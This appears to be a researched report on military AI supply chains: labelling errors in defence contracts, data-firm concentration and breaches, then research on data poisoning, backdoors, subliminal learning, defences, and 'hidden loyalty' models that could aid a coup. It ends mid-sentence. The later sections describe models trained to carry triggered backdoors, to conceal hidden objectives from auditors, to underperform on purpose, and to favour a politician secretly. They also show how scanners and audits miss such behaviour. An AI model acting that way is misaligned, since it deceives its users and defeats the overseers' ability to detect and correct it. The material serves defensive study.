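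The model learned from old camera pictures. Labellers marked each one as a threat or harmless after reading the patrol's report of what happened next. Their instructions were to count as a threat any driver who attacked or did not stop at the first signal. A quarter of the harmless drivers had not seen the signal, so the labellers wrongly marked that share (q = 0.25) of the harmless cases as threats.

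Of every 1,000 pickups, 200 were real threats and 800 were harmless. The labellers marked all 200 threats correctly but added 200 of the harmless ones, which makes 400. The camera pictures do not show which drivers will miss the signal, so a model that learns the labels perfectly reports

p + q(1 − p) = 0.20 + 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.40

for every pickup after dark. That is above the threshold, so the soldiers get an alert each time, although four in five of the drivers are harmless. Even q = 0.19 would have been enough to trigger the alerts.

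Before delivery, the engineers test the model on another 1,000 pickups it has never seen. The same labellers have marked these under the same instructions, so about 400 count as threats. The model predicted 40%, so it appears exactly right. A model that reported the true 20% would fail this test. More test pictures would not help, because their labels would contain the same error.

Answers from another source would quickly reveal the error. Half of the vehicles marked as threats were harmless, so if investigators established the truth about ten of the marked vehicles, the chance of finding no mistake would be about one in a thousand. Such answers are hard to get during a war, because after a strike on a vehicle there may be nobody left to ask. A buyer who knew q could also correct the figure by arithmetic, since (0.40 − 0.25) ÷ (1 − 0.25) = 0.20, but only someone who had examined the labelling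 rule would know to look for q.

Most of the military labelling that companies describe in public is simpler than this, because it concerns objects such as aircraft and buildings rather than intentions. But the armed forces want more than object labels. Vice Admiral Whitworth, then head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), said that labelling mattered for separating combatants from non-combatants, which he called one of the hardest things in targeting, according to Breaking Defense's *NGA slates $700M for AI data labeling; launches standard model push* (2024). If experts with decades of experience find this distinction hard, their instructions to labellers will contain some bad rules.

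The risk is greater if one company supplies both the training labels and the test. Harris (2026) reports in *Scale AI Expands Pentagon AI Partnership to $500 Million* that Scale AI, one of the Pentagon's main data contractors, sells it a platform to "build, test, and deploy" vision models on data that Scale has labelled. Scale's labellers also produce the "ground truth", or the answers that engineers treat as correct, for target recognition. This does not show that the Pentagon relies on Scale's answers alone. In 2024, NGA started a pilot scheme to accredit vision models by assessing how developers built and tested them. The scheme could catch the checkpoint error if assessors asked who labelled the test pictures and under what rules.

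### Gig workers on Project Maven

In October 2017 Google sent raw images for Project Maven to CrowdFlower, later renamed Figure Eight, which split jobs into very small online tasks for workers around the world. The workers marked buildings, trees and other objects so that Google's program could learn to tell them apart. A Figure Eight account executive confirmed that the workers did not know the work was for Google or the military, and said that most customers stayed anonymous.

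Sites of this kind paid as little as $1 an hour, though The Intercept does not report what the Maven workers earned or where they lived. Figure Eight had many users in Venezuela, Indonesia and Russia as well as the United States, so people in a rival state might have helped train a Pentagon system without knowing it.

Appen held defence contracts worth $17 million between 2005 and 2020, mostly for speech and language data. One $145,000 contract was connected with the Rivet Joint, an American spy plane that intercepts communications. Some of Appen's Somali transcribers lived in Kenya, including one who was a refugee in the Kakuma camp. He and his friends used to ask each other what the recordings were for. Reporters who interviewed nine former Appen managers could not establish whether his work went to the military. All nine said the company closely guarded the details of its military projects.

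### Scale AI and Enabled Intelligence

American staff with security clearances now do much of this work for the military. Scale AI runs a centre in St. Louis with hundreds of labellers, more than 100 of them cleared for secret work. Most came from other jobs, such as nursing or making coffee, and specialists in satellite imagery trained them. They label pictures from satellites, drones and radar, and some now train language models to use military terms.

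The Army gave Scale a research contract worth $99.5 million in August 2025, according to GovConWire. A month later the Pentagon's AI office signed an agreement with the company capped at $100 million, and in May 2026 it raised the cap to $500 million (Washington Technology's *DOD grows Scale AI agreement to $500M* (2026)). Any part of the Pentagon can order work under the agreement without inviting other bids. This saves time but gives rivals fewer chances to compete for new projects.

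Scale had worked on Maven for four years but lost what NGA officials call the government's largest labelling project to a much smaller company, Enabled Intelligence. In September 2025 NGA gave Enabled the contract, called Sequoia, which is worth up to $708.3 million over seven years if the agency extends it by four years after the first three (Washington Technology's *Enabled Intelligence books $708M data labeling contract* (2025)). NGA had designed the contract for a single winner (NGA, 2024).

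Enabled labels all its data in its own offices. Its staff mark aircraft, other military equipment, changes in coastlines and the effects of wildfires, according to Observer's *This A.I. Startup Hiring Neurodivergent Workers Beats Scale AI in Major Defense*. It had more than 130 employees, 60% of them neurodivergent, and its chief executive says many of them are unusually good at detailed work. The company doubled its staff in the last week of October 2025 and again by early November, so about three in four employees were new as the work got under way.

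### What the quality checks cover

Enabled works to a standard of 95% accuracy, according to Seekr, an AI company and one of its subcontractors. In a set of a million labels, that would allow 50,000 errors. If they were scattered at random, a model could probably learn to ignore most of them. But if farm tractors made up 5% of the vehicles and the labellers marked every one as a rocket launcher, the set would still be 95% accurate.

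The figure also depends on who decides what is correct. In the checkpoint example, labellers who followed their instructions perfectly would score 100%, because the gold standard would contain the same mistake.

Companies check some labels by having a second person accept, correct or send back each one. Element 84, which manages labelling projects, warns that checking every label may be impossible on large ones. Scale also employs team leaders who watch for patterns of poor work and train junior labellers to avoid them. Seekr is supplying Enabled with AI agents to speed up labelling and checking, according to ExecutiveBiz. If the same model proposes and checks the labels, the check will be much less useful.

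The military's own reviews have concentrated on contracts and security. The Pentagon inspector general's *Evaluation of Contract Monitoring and Management for Project Maven* (2022) examined four contracts and a cooperative agreement. The Maven team met its contractors weekly and checked how well each new software version performed. But it had not written down its measures and procedures, so they might have been lost when staff left. The team supplied written procedures before the evaluation ended.

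That is fairly good supervision of contractors, but the inspector general did not ask whether the labels were right. An earlier audit, in 2020, found that four defence organisations and two contractors did not consistently protect their AI data against intruders or their own staff. NGA says it has produced millions of labels, and Scale says it has produced 100 million. Neither appears to publish how often its labellers disagree, which would better show a buyer where the labelling rules are unclear.

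### Meta's investment in Scale

The companies that train the leading models also buy data from a small number of firms. In June 2025 one of these companies, Meta, paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale, which supplied data to its rivals. The shares carried no votes, according to Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025). But Scale's founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, moved to Meta to run its AI research while remaining a director of Scale.

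Scale's other customers had reason to worry, because a labelling order shows what a company is trying to teach its next model, and Meta might now see those orders. Google, Microsoft and xAI were reportedly looking for ways to distance themselves, according to Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI plans to continue working with Scale AI*. OpenAI's finance chief said it would stay, but three days after Nolan's report, news came that OpenAI was leaving (Metz (2025), in *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal*). Scale had provided only a small part of OpenAI's data, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI Begins ‘Phasing Out’ Scale AI, but It’s Not Because of Meta* reports that the Meta deal was not the reason OpenAI left.

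Scale laid off staff in July but survived. By September its new chief executive, Jason Droege, was claiming that the company had grown every month since the deal (Axios' *Scale AI's Jason Droege* (2025)). The Pentagon's orders helped. But the Pentagon would have had little say if the departures had ruined Scale, even though some Pentagon projects relied on the company.

The speed of these exits suggests that model providers can replace a data firm much more easily than the military could replace Palantir. The providers hold the finished data and can send the next batch of work elsewhere. Some went to Mercor, which recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to write and judge training examples. Its chief executive boasted of a "huge influx of demand" from customers leaving Scale.

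### The breach at Mercor

In March 2026 hackers planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a free software library that many companies use to connect their programs to AI models. One of those companies was Mercor, a startup whose customers included Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, according to Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*. The attack on this one library therefore put the secrets of three competing laboratories at risk.

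The workers' losses are the best established. The Mercor breach exposed contractors' biometric data and pictures of their computer screens, and at least seven class actions followed, according to the OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026). One of the suits covers more than 40,000 people.

The hackers who breached Mercor may have taken details of how AI laboratories train their models, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). A hacking group called Lapsus$ claimed to have more than 4 terabytes of data, but Mercor had not confirmed this (TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach*). Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely. OpenAI and Anthropic investigated, and OpenAI continued its projects in the meantime.

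These reports describe theft and do not claim that anyone altered training data. But an intruder who can copy examples may also be able to change them, and a change would be harder to discover than a theft. In experiments, researchers have altered a model's behaviour with only a few hundred documents.

Shared suppliers also weaken the case for buying from several model providers. When the Pentagon moved from Claude to ChatGPT, the developers of both models were Mercor customers. If the same experts had written faulty examples for both, the new model might have made the same mistakes as the old one. Nobody has shown that this happened, and each laboratory sets its own instructions, but a buyer cannot rule it out without knowing who prepared the data.

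### How much power data workers have

An individual labeller has very little power. Suppose 100 people share the checkpoint work equally and one of them marks every harmless driver as a threat. Then q is 0.01 and the model outputs 0.208, far below the threshold. It would take 25 such people to do as much damage as one sentence in the instructions did. The hidden gold-standard items would also expose the saboteur within a day or so.

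Labellers are paid little because they are easy to replace. Scale AI's *Data Labeling Quality Specialist* (2024) advertised a post in St. Louis at $18 to $24 an hour, or at most about $50,000 a year, even though the job required a Secret clearance. Scale AI's *Operations Program Manager (Computer Vision), Public Sector* lists a salary of $116,000 to $177,000 for the managers who run military labelling projects there. These managers must deliver the data on time, and they also help design the quality checks. A manager who is running late has a reason to make the checks easier, and the labellers are in no position to object.

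People who do not know what their work is for cannot refuse it on principle. Google's employees could protest against Maven because they knew about it. The Figure Eight executive knew of no discontent among the workers who had labelled the images. Ignorance also makes deliberate sabotage difficult, which a security officer may welcome. But it can make the data less accurate. A Somali transcriber who knew that analysts would search the recordings for names might have warned that the spelling rule would hide some of them. The Data Labellers Association, founded in Kenya in 2025, wants companies to tell workers who the customer is and what the work is for.

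Engineers who control the filters have more power than anyone who labels images. An engineer could remove a whole subject from the training data with a few lines of code, and nobody could detect the omission by checking a sample of the remaining labels. The provider can review such changes, as xAI promised to do for its prompts. Outsiders would find a deleted subject much harder to notice than Grok's remarks about South Africa.

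These engineers and managers can be replaced too, but their decisions tend to outlast them. When Enabled took over the labelling for Maven, NGA already had years of labels. If Enabled had changed the definition of a truck, the agency would have had to relabel the old pictures or train its models on two definitions. It was probably easier to keep the existing rules.

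## Experiments on poisoning training data

The people who prepare training data can add harmful material as well as leave out useful material. Data poisoning means adding material to the training data to change a model's behaviour without the user's knowledge. It can create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that the model shows only when a particular signal, the trigger, is present. Most of what researchers know about backdoors in language models comes from experiments in which they poisoned their own models.

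### How a model learns a backdoor

Pre-training adjusts a model's weights to raise p, the probability it gives to the word that comes next, which lowers a penalty of −log(p). Suppose a rare phrase occurs in a few hundred documents, always followed by the same strange sentence. At first the model might give each word of that sentence a probability of 0.0001, for a penalty of 9.2 per word. Raising the probability to 0.5 after the phrase would reduce the penalty to 0.7, so each of these documents moves the weights a little in that direction.

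The other training documents do little to counteract the backdoor because they do not contain the trigger phrase. The model therefore writes normally until the phrase appears. Fine-tuning can create a backdoor in the same way.

Ordinary tests miss a backdoor because the tester doesn't know the trigger. If the trigger is three words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 50,000³, or 125 trillion, possibilities, and a program that tried a million every second would need about four years to try them all. General tests don't reveal the backdoor either. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) compared a poisoned model with the clean original on eight standard tests, and no score differed by more than one percentage point. The Pentagon's tests of each new Claude model would also miss a backdoor unless a tester happened to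 use the trigger.

### Earlier experiments

Developers cannot check billions of web pages by hand, so researchers had long argued that somebody could slip poisoned pages into the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues examined ten popular datasets and found two ways to guarantee that altered material would enter such datasets. Both worked because many publishers do not distribute their datasets as fixed files, so a developer may download something different from what the compilers saw. At the time, Carlini's team knew of no real attack on a dataset of this size.

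In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues tested whether a developer could train a backdoor away. They fine-tuned a model from Anthropic's Claude family to have backdoors, which they called "sleeper agents", and then gave it standard safety training. The backdoors survived further fine-tuning, training on human ratings, and adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model against them. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), adversarial training sometimes taught models to recognise their triggers better, which made the backdoor harder to find.

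The sleeper agents experiment showed that a backdoor can last, but it did not show that one is easy to plant, because the researchers controlled the fine-tuning. Studies of attacks by outsiders usually assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. On that assumption, larger models would be safer, because they are usually trained on more data and an attacker would have to write far more text to poison them.

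### The 250-document result

Souly and Rando's team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, tested this assumption in October 2025. They trained models from scratch in four sizes, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (roughly the same as weights). The standard amount of training text was about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, which earlier research had found to be efficient. The team also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the standard amount of clean text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. They trained three models for each of the 24 combinations, or 72 in all.

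The backdoor made a model write gibberish after the trigger. To measure this, the researchers used perplexity, which for a text of N tokens is

exp(−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) ÷ N),

where each p is the probability the model gave to one token. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was on average as unsure as if it had to choose among 20 equally likely tokens. The researchers had each model continue 300 test excerpts with and without the trigger. A rise of more than 50 meant clearly damaged text, and they counted it as a successful attack.

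The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents and succeeded at every size with 250. The last column below comes from a chart in Anthropic's account of the study, and the token counts for the two middle sizes follow from the rule of 20 tokens per parameter.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 poisoned documents | Rise in perplexity late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
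| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | About 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | About 410 to 520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | About 400 to 500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | About 400 to 500 |

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000. Dividing by the size of the training set gives

420,000 ÷ 12 billion = 0.0035%

for the smallest model and

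420,000 ÷ 260 billion = 0.00016%

for the largest. The share fell by a factor of about 22, yet the backdoor did not get weaker. If an attacker had really needed 0.1% of the data, poisoning the largest model would have taken about 155,000 documents of this length. A larger training set therefore gave no protection by dilution.

Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the extra clean text. Clean text also seldom contains the trigger, so it probably does little to correct the model. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) found that damage to a model's general quality, by contrast, grows with the share of poisoned text, though it used larger shares than studies of backdoors do. A saboteur who wanted to make a model worse at everything would therefore need much more poisoned text than one who wanted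 a single hidden behaviour.

The result also held for a second backdoor, which made an existing open model switch from English to German. The researchers varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on.

Fine-tuning gave similar results. The researchers trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 to 100,000 examples to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present, and the amount of clean data made little difference. They also used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to teach GPT-3.5 Turbo the switch to German. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough to make the backdoor work more than 80% of the time, whether the full training set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. In May 2026, *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* reported that a model with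 7 billion parameters needed fewer poisoned examples in fine-tuning than one with 1.5 billion, while its accuracy on clean tasks stayed above 96%.

### Larger models and later training

The 250-document experiment tested models of up to 13 billion parameters, and the researchers put the documents directly into the training data rather than posting them online. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more harmful behaviours, which earlier work had found harder to plant. Some reports overstate the result. ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation*, an article for military contractors and officials, says that 250 documents posted online are enough to plant a backdoor in a model "of any size" and points out that the Pentagon uses commercial models.

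The gibberish was also harmless in itself, and a user would notice it at once, but it could still matter in a war. If the report assistant wrote nonsense whenever a report contained a certain phrase, an enemy who knew the phrase could put it in a radio message and disable the assistant for a while. A backdoor that lowered the ranking of certain sites would be much harder to notice, and none of these experiments tested anything like it.

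It is also uncertain whether a backdoor planted in pre-training survives the later training that turns a model into a commercial product. Souly and colleagues did not put their 72 models through this training. In a smaller test on GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 corrective examples were enough to cut the German backdoor's success rate to below 30%, and similar training almost eliminated it in the open model. This is encouraging, but the researchers could use German questions with English answers as corrective examples because they knew which behaviour to correct. A real developer would not know this.

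Two experiments in 2026 reached opposite conclusions about the effect of model size. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that a backdoor planted in pre-training could survive clean later training and make an agent run a harmful command. The backdoor grew stronger as models grew from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Their largest model misbehaved at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of prompts. If every try had the same chance, that would be only about 8% per try, but an agent in daily use gets many tries. They also poisoned 0.1% of the data, which is about 240 times as much text as 250 of the earlier documents. When they used only 2,500 documents and a different trigger, the agent misbehaved on 1.4% of prompts. A backdoor that makes an agent act may therefore take far more than 250 documents, at least in small models.

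*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning removed more of the poison's effect from larger models. The researchers trained models to favour one company over a rival, for example Boeing over Airbus. After fine-tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the bias, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%. This bias appeared without a trigger, which may explain why the two teams' results disagree. Training a model to chat changes how it answers ordinary questions about companies, but has little effect on behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger. Neither team tested a model close in size to the leading commercial ones.

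### Subliminal learning

A trait can also pass from one model to another through data that seems unrelated to it. Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. In the standard experiment, the researchers tell a "teacher" model to love cats and have it continue lists of random numbers. They delete every answer that contains anything except numbers and fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often names cats.

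One hypothesis is that a model cannot raise the probability of one word without also raising that of certain unrelated words. A teacher model that is more likely to say "cat" would then produce slightly different numbers, and a student model trained to imitate them would also become more likely to say "cat". These links differ between models, which would explain why Cloud and colleagues found that the trait passed through numbers mostly when teacher and student came from the same base model.

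Later studies disagree about how strict this condition is. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained another copy of Qwen and a Llama model on a million number lists written by a Qwen model. The Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the settings. The Llama student named cats in a few percent of its answers, compared with none of 1,000 before training. A shared origin therefore seems to make the effect much stronger but is not strictly necessary. Traits may also pass between model families more easily through ordinary sentences than through numbers.

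Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, consider the effect fragile. They found that it vanished when they fine-tuned all the weights instead of using LoRA, which takes less computation because it trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. The effect usually also vanished when they changed the system prompt. One student model named the wolf in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% with none. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) contradicts part of this, since it found the effect without LoRA and between models with different starting weights, data and designs. Both results may be right, because those experiments used base models, which had not yet been trained to chat.

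Most of this research concerns models' favourite animals, but *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a teacher model can pass a backdoor or a tendency to cheat on tasks to a student model in the same way. The outcome depended heavily on the exact setup.

An integrator that uses one copy of a model to write training examples for another copy meets the shared-origin condition. If somebody had trained the first copy to play down reports from one region, the second copy might pick up the habit from summaries of other regions, even if every summary was accurate and a reviewer had approved it. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) supports this worry. Student models trained on faithful paraphrases of unrelated text, written by a teacher model that preferred dolphins, became 19.1 percentage points more likely to prefer dolphins. The increase was still 18.1 points when the text contradicted that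 preference.

### Defences and their error rates

The simplest defence is a provenance record, which lists where each document came from and who has changed it. A developer can also store a fingerprint of every file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Carlini and colleagues supplied a fingerprint check for the most widely used program for downloading datasets. For sites that anyone can edit, they recommended copying pages in random order or waiting long enough for moderators to undo vandalism.

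Fingerprints cannot detect text that was poisoned before the developer took them. Investigators can still use a provenance record afterwards to find other documents from the same source. Such a record is also one of the few promising defences against subliminal learning, because it identifies the model that wrote the data, which testers can then question directly. No one seems to have measured how often provenance checks fail.

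Filters remove suspicious or poor text before training. In a simulation by Graf and colleagues, standard filters removed 94.5% of web pages with planted comments and 92.8% of pages with ordinary comments. The filters were removing low-quality pages in general and could hardly tell the poisoned ones apart. Having another model rewrite the text removed gibberish and similar poison, but about two-thirds of planted false claims survived.

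A filter for poisoned documents would have to be extremely accurate. If 5,000 poisoned documents reached it and 250 were enough for a backdoor, it would need to catch more than 95% of them. If it wrongly flagged one clean document in 1,000, it would discard a million good ones from a collection of a billion. Ordinary military reports are full of call signs and grid references that a filter could mistake for triggers.

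Backdoor scanners examine a finished model. The detector in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) measures how unusual the changes from fine-tuning are, and flags a model that scores higher than every clean model in a comparison set. It flagged every backdoored model in the paper. But in one test it also flagged 2 of 6 clean models, which the researchers had trained more slowly than the others. After a correction, it flagged none of the 6 and still caught all 50 backdoored models in that test.

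Zero false alarms in six is weak evidence. If the true rate were 39%, six clean models in a row would still pass about 5% of the time, since

0.61⁶ ≈ 0.05.

The researchers also worked with small models, and for one model family the threshold rested on a single clean example.

A second scanner did worse. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes a test of it on 22 models, 5 of which had backdoors. The scanner identified 4 of the 5 and labelled the other "suspicious", but it also gave that label to all 17 clean models, so a buyer would learn almost nothing from it. The researchers had also adjusted the scanner using these same models, and they warn that the counts do not show how accurate it would be on others.

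Both scanners need the model's weights, so a customer who can access a model only through the provider's computers cannot use either one. The first scanner also needs clean models for comparison, which a ministry might not have.

Tools for detecting subliminal traits are at an earlier stage. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) proposes a way to find such traits in a dataset without knowing in advance what to look for. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) compares a model's internal activity before and after training, which can reveal a behaviour that people cannot find by reading the data.

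Hu and colleagues argue that developers cannot guarantee clean data, so it is more practical to check an agent's actions before it takes them. The operator can give the agent few permissions, run it in an isolated environment and require a person to confirm risky commands. These measures would stop many harmful commands but would do little about a report assistant that ranked one site too low, because the assistant would have stayed within its permissions.

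### Outsiders and insiders

An outsider must first get text into the training data. Graf and colleagues estimated the odds for comments on web pages, without posting anything on live sites. They found comment sections on 3.4% of pages. The program that extracts text kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of the pages then survived the filters:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

At that rate, an attacker would have to try to poison about 190,000 pages to get 250 into the final data. Automated posting could make this feasible. But the planted comments averaged 37.5 words, while the documents in the 250-document experiment averaged 1,680 tokens. If the amount of text matters as well as the number of pages, the attacker would need many more pages.

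A state that runs its own websites could plant poisoned text there instead of in comment sections. The Pravda network already has pages in Common Crawl, though there is no sign that they contain triggers. Its pages would still have to pass the developer's filters, and any backdoor would have to survive training that the network's operators could neither see nor control.

An insider avoids most of these obstacles. Someone at a data firm or a model provider can add examples to the fine-tuning data after the filters have run, and may know what training comes next. Anthropic argues that attackers' main difficulty has always been access to the data, not the number of documents they can insert. If so, the 250-document result makes less difference to insiders, who already had access. Souly and colleagues note that developers often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker might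 infiltrate, but researchers have studied this risk less.

Some people fall between these two positions. If an integrator downloads a public dataset or a ready-made model from a stranger, that stranger effectively becomes part of its supply chain. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trained to betray*, a Microsoft security report, that poisoned datasets and poisoned copies of models can cause coding agents to run an attacker's code.

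Insiders do have one disadvantage, which is that fine-tuning sets are small enough for people to check. Suppose an insider hides 90 poisoned examples among 10,000, and a reviewer reads 500 at random. The chance that the reviewer sees none of the 90 is

0.991⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.01.

If 250 of the 260 million documents in a pre-training set are poisoned, a reviewer who reads 500 has about one chance in 2,000 of seeing a poisoned one. But reviewing samples is a good defence against insiders, as long as the reviewer can recognise a poisoned example and the insider isn't one of the managers who help design the quality checks.

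An insider with access to a model's finished weights can corrupt it without touching the training data. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, researchers changed 1.1% of a model's weights to insert false medical facts, and the model did as well as before on other biomedical tasks. They tested the method on 1,025 false statements. Checking the training data would not reveal such a change, but checking the weights against an earlier fingerprint would, if the fingerprint was taken by someone the insider could not influence.

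## Models with a hidden loyalty

An insider who can alter a model's training might try to make the model advance the interests of one person or group while it appears to serve whoever is using it. Researchers call this a secret or hidden loyalty, and it is more ambitious than a backdoor. There is no confirmed case in a commercial model, but researchers have trained limited versions into small models. Some researchers fear that a hidden loyalty in military AI could help a few people seize a government.

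### Why a coup needs so many people

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set out this fear in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which the research organisation Forethought published. They begin by pointing out that a coup requires many people. A general who wants to occupy a parliament needs soldiers to hold the building, officers to pass on orders and officials to keep the state running afterwards. Any of them can refuse, stall or warn somebody. The need for their cooperation protects against both military coups and power grabs by the government itself.

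AI could remove the protection by doing the work of those soldiers and officials. If a model that controlled the drones and ran the offices served the general, he would need very few human helpers. This is still a forecast, because armed forces would first have to give AI far more authority than it has in Maven, where, according to Palantir, people still approve every target.

Davidson and colleagues distinguish three ways in which AI could give a small group this power. With open loyalty, a head of government might order that the army's AI obey him personally, and everyone working with it would know. With a hidden loyalty, the AI would obey him secretly while the army believed it followed the normal chain of command. With exclusive access, a few people have a much stronger model than anyone else and use it to plan, persuade or break into computers, and the model does not have to be loyal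 to them. Anthropic had a mild form of exclusive access in April 2026, when it alone decided who else could use Mythos Preview.

Courts, legislators and officers can at least try to resist an open loyalty. The 2026 position paper *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues that hidden loyalties need technical defences because public scrutiny cannot work on loyalties the public doesn't know about.

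*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* also sorts hidden loyalties by scope, meaning how often they come into play and how freely the model chooses what to do. A narrow loyalty might make the hypothetical report assistant leave one company's factories off its list whenever a report contained a certain code word. This is simply a backdoor that benefits a particular company. With a broad loyalty, the assistant would look for ways to help that company in every report and choose the means itself. Grok 4's searches for Musk's opinion do not meet the definition of a hidden loyalty, because xAI apparently did not intend them and users could see them.

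### What a plotter would have to achieve

Someone would have to train the loyalty into the model, and the loyalty would have to survive any later training. Testers would have to miss it, and an army would have to use the model for something important. The evidence is stronger for some of these steps than for others.

The most direct experiment is by Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*. They trained three sizes of Qwen-2.5, an open-weight model, to favour a particular politician. The models were meant to encourage acts such as political violence or sabotage when a user held extreme views that would benefit the politician if acted on. In every other conversation, they were meant to behave like ordinary assistants.

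All three models showed the trained behavior in about 70% of new test conversations meant to trigger it. They showed it in at most 2.5% of similar conversations where the user did not hold such views, and in at most 1% where a different politician stood to gain. Model size, up to 32 billion parameters, made no difference. Training the loyalty was much harder than planting a backdoor. It took about 60,000 conversations, while a fixed trigger phrase worked every time after fewer than 1,000 training examples.

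A person with full control of the final training can give a fairly small model a narrow loyalty. Nobody has shown this for a broad loyalty, which the research agenda lists as an open question. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, think current models lack the intelligence, agency and awareness of their situation to scheme on somebody's behalf, but may acquire them soon.

There is only indirect evidence that a hidden loyalty would survive further training. The 2024 sleeper agent models kept their backdoors through safety training, but those backdoors were simple responses to a trigger. Lamerton and Roger added the loyalty to models that had already finished their normal training, so their main results provide little evidence about whether it would survive more training.

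The Pentagon already runs commercial models on classified networks, and a compromised model could get onto them the same way. Whether it would have enough authority there to help a coup is conjecture, as is the idea that a disloyal model could corrupt its successors. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report by the testing organisation Apollo Research, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) consider such corruption plausible because developers now use AI agents for much of the work on new models.

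### Can auditors find it?

Researchers have studied the testing step most. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in the way its answers were scored, and to conceal this. They then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with the model, and three succeeded. Tools that examine a model's internal activity can recover the objective, but only with access to its weights. In a similar exercise in 2025, by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, access to the models' answers alone was not enough to identify those that were underperforming on purpose.

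Games with human teams are slow, and a team cannot play again once it knows the answer, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an AI investigator in *AuditBench*. By varying the training, they made 56 models from a version of Meta's Llama. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as constant flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and was trained not to confess it. The investigator investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each investigation. An investigation succeeded if any guess was correct.

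Lamerton and Roger tried five scripted methods on their own models, such as asking outright about a loyalty or supplying the first words of the answer. They collected 30 answers for each method and model.

| Experiment | What the auditors had | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | Access that varied by team | 3 of 4 teams |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Ordinary chat | 35.5% of investigations |
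| Sheshadri and colleagues | Chat, plus a tool that has the model continue many raw texts | 58.0% of investigations |
| Lamerton and Roger | Scripted tests, without knowing whom the model favoured | 0% of answers |
| Lamerton and Roger | Scripted tests, knowing whom it favoured | 0% to 17% of answers, depending on method and model |

These rates are not comparable. Flattery shows up in almost any conversation, so it raises the *AuditBench* average, and readers cannot tell from that average how often the investigator found the preference for Russia. Allowing ten guesses is also generous, because a ministry that acted on them would have at least nine false leads to investigate.

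The 17% in the last row is better news for auditors than it looks. It means that 5 of 30 answers gave the loyalty away, and an auditor needs only one. At that rate the chance of seeing nothing in 30 answers is

0.83³⁰ ≈ 0.004.

An auditor who already suspected the right person would therefore probably have caught that model. Auditors using the same methods without a suspect found nothing, even when they knew what kind of conversation would trigger the behaviour.

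### If a government buys access only

Reading the training data worked best for Lamerton and Roger. They had another AI model rate 100 random training conversations for how worrying they were. When one conversation in eight was planted, seven got the top rating, and five of those were planted. When one in 32 was planted, three got the top rating, and one of those was planted. Finding one planted conversation is enough to start an investigation. A government that buys only access to a model cannot read the training data, so it has to rely on the provider or on an auditor the provider lets in.

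Having the weights would help a government less than one might expect. In *AuditBench*, the tools that examined a model's internal activity did worse on average than the best tools that used only prompts. But those prompting tools need more access than an ordinary chat window gives. The best one feeds the model plain text without the usual chat format, and others choose the first words of its answer or have it write the user's next message. A provider can easily offer or withhold these functions, so a government should ask for them before signing a contract.

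The buyer could also work through a list of suspects. Suppose testers name 50 people, companies and states, think of 100 situations in which each might benefit, and hold 20 conversations for every pairing:

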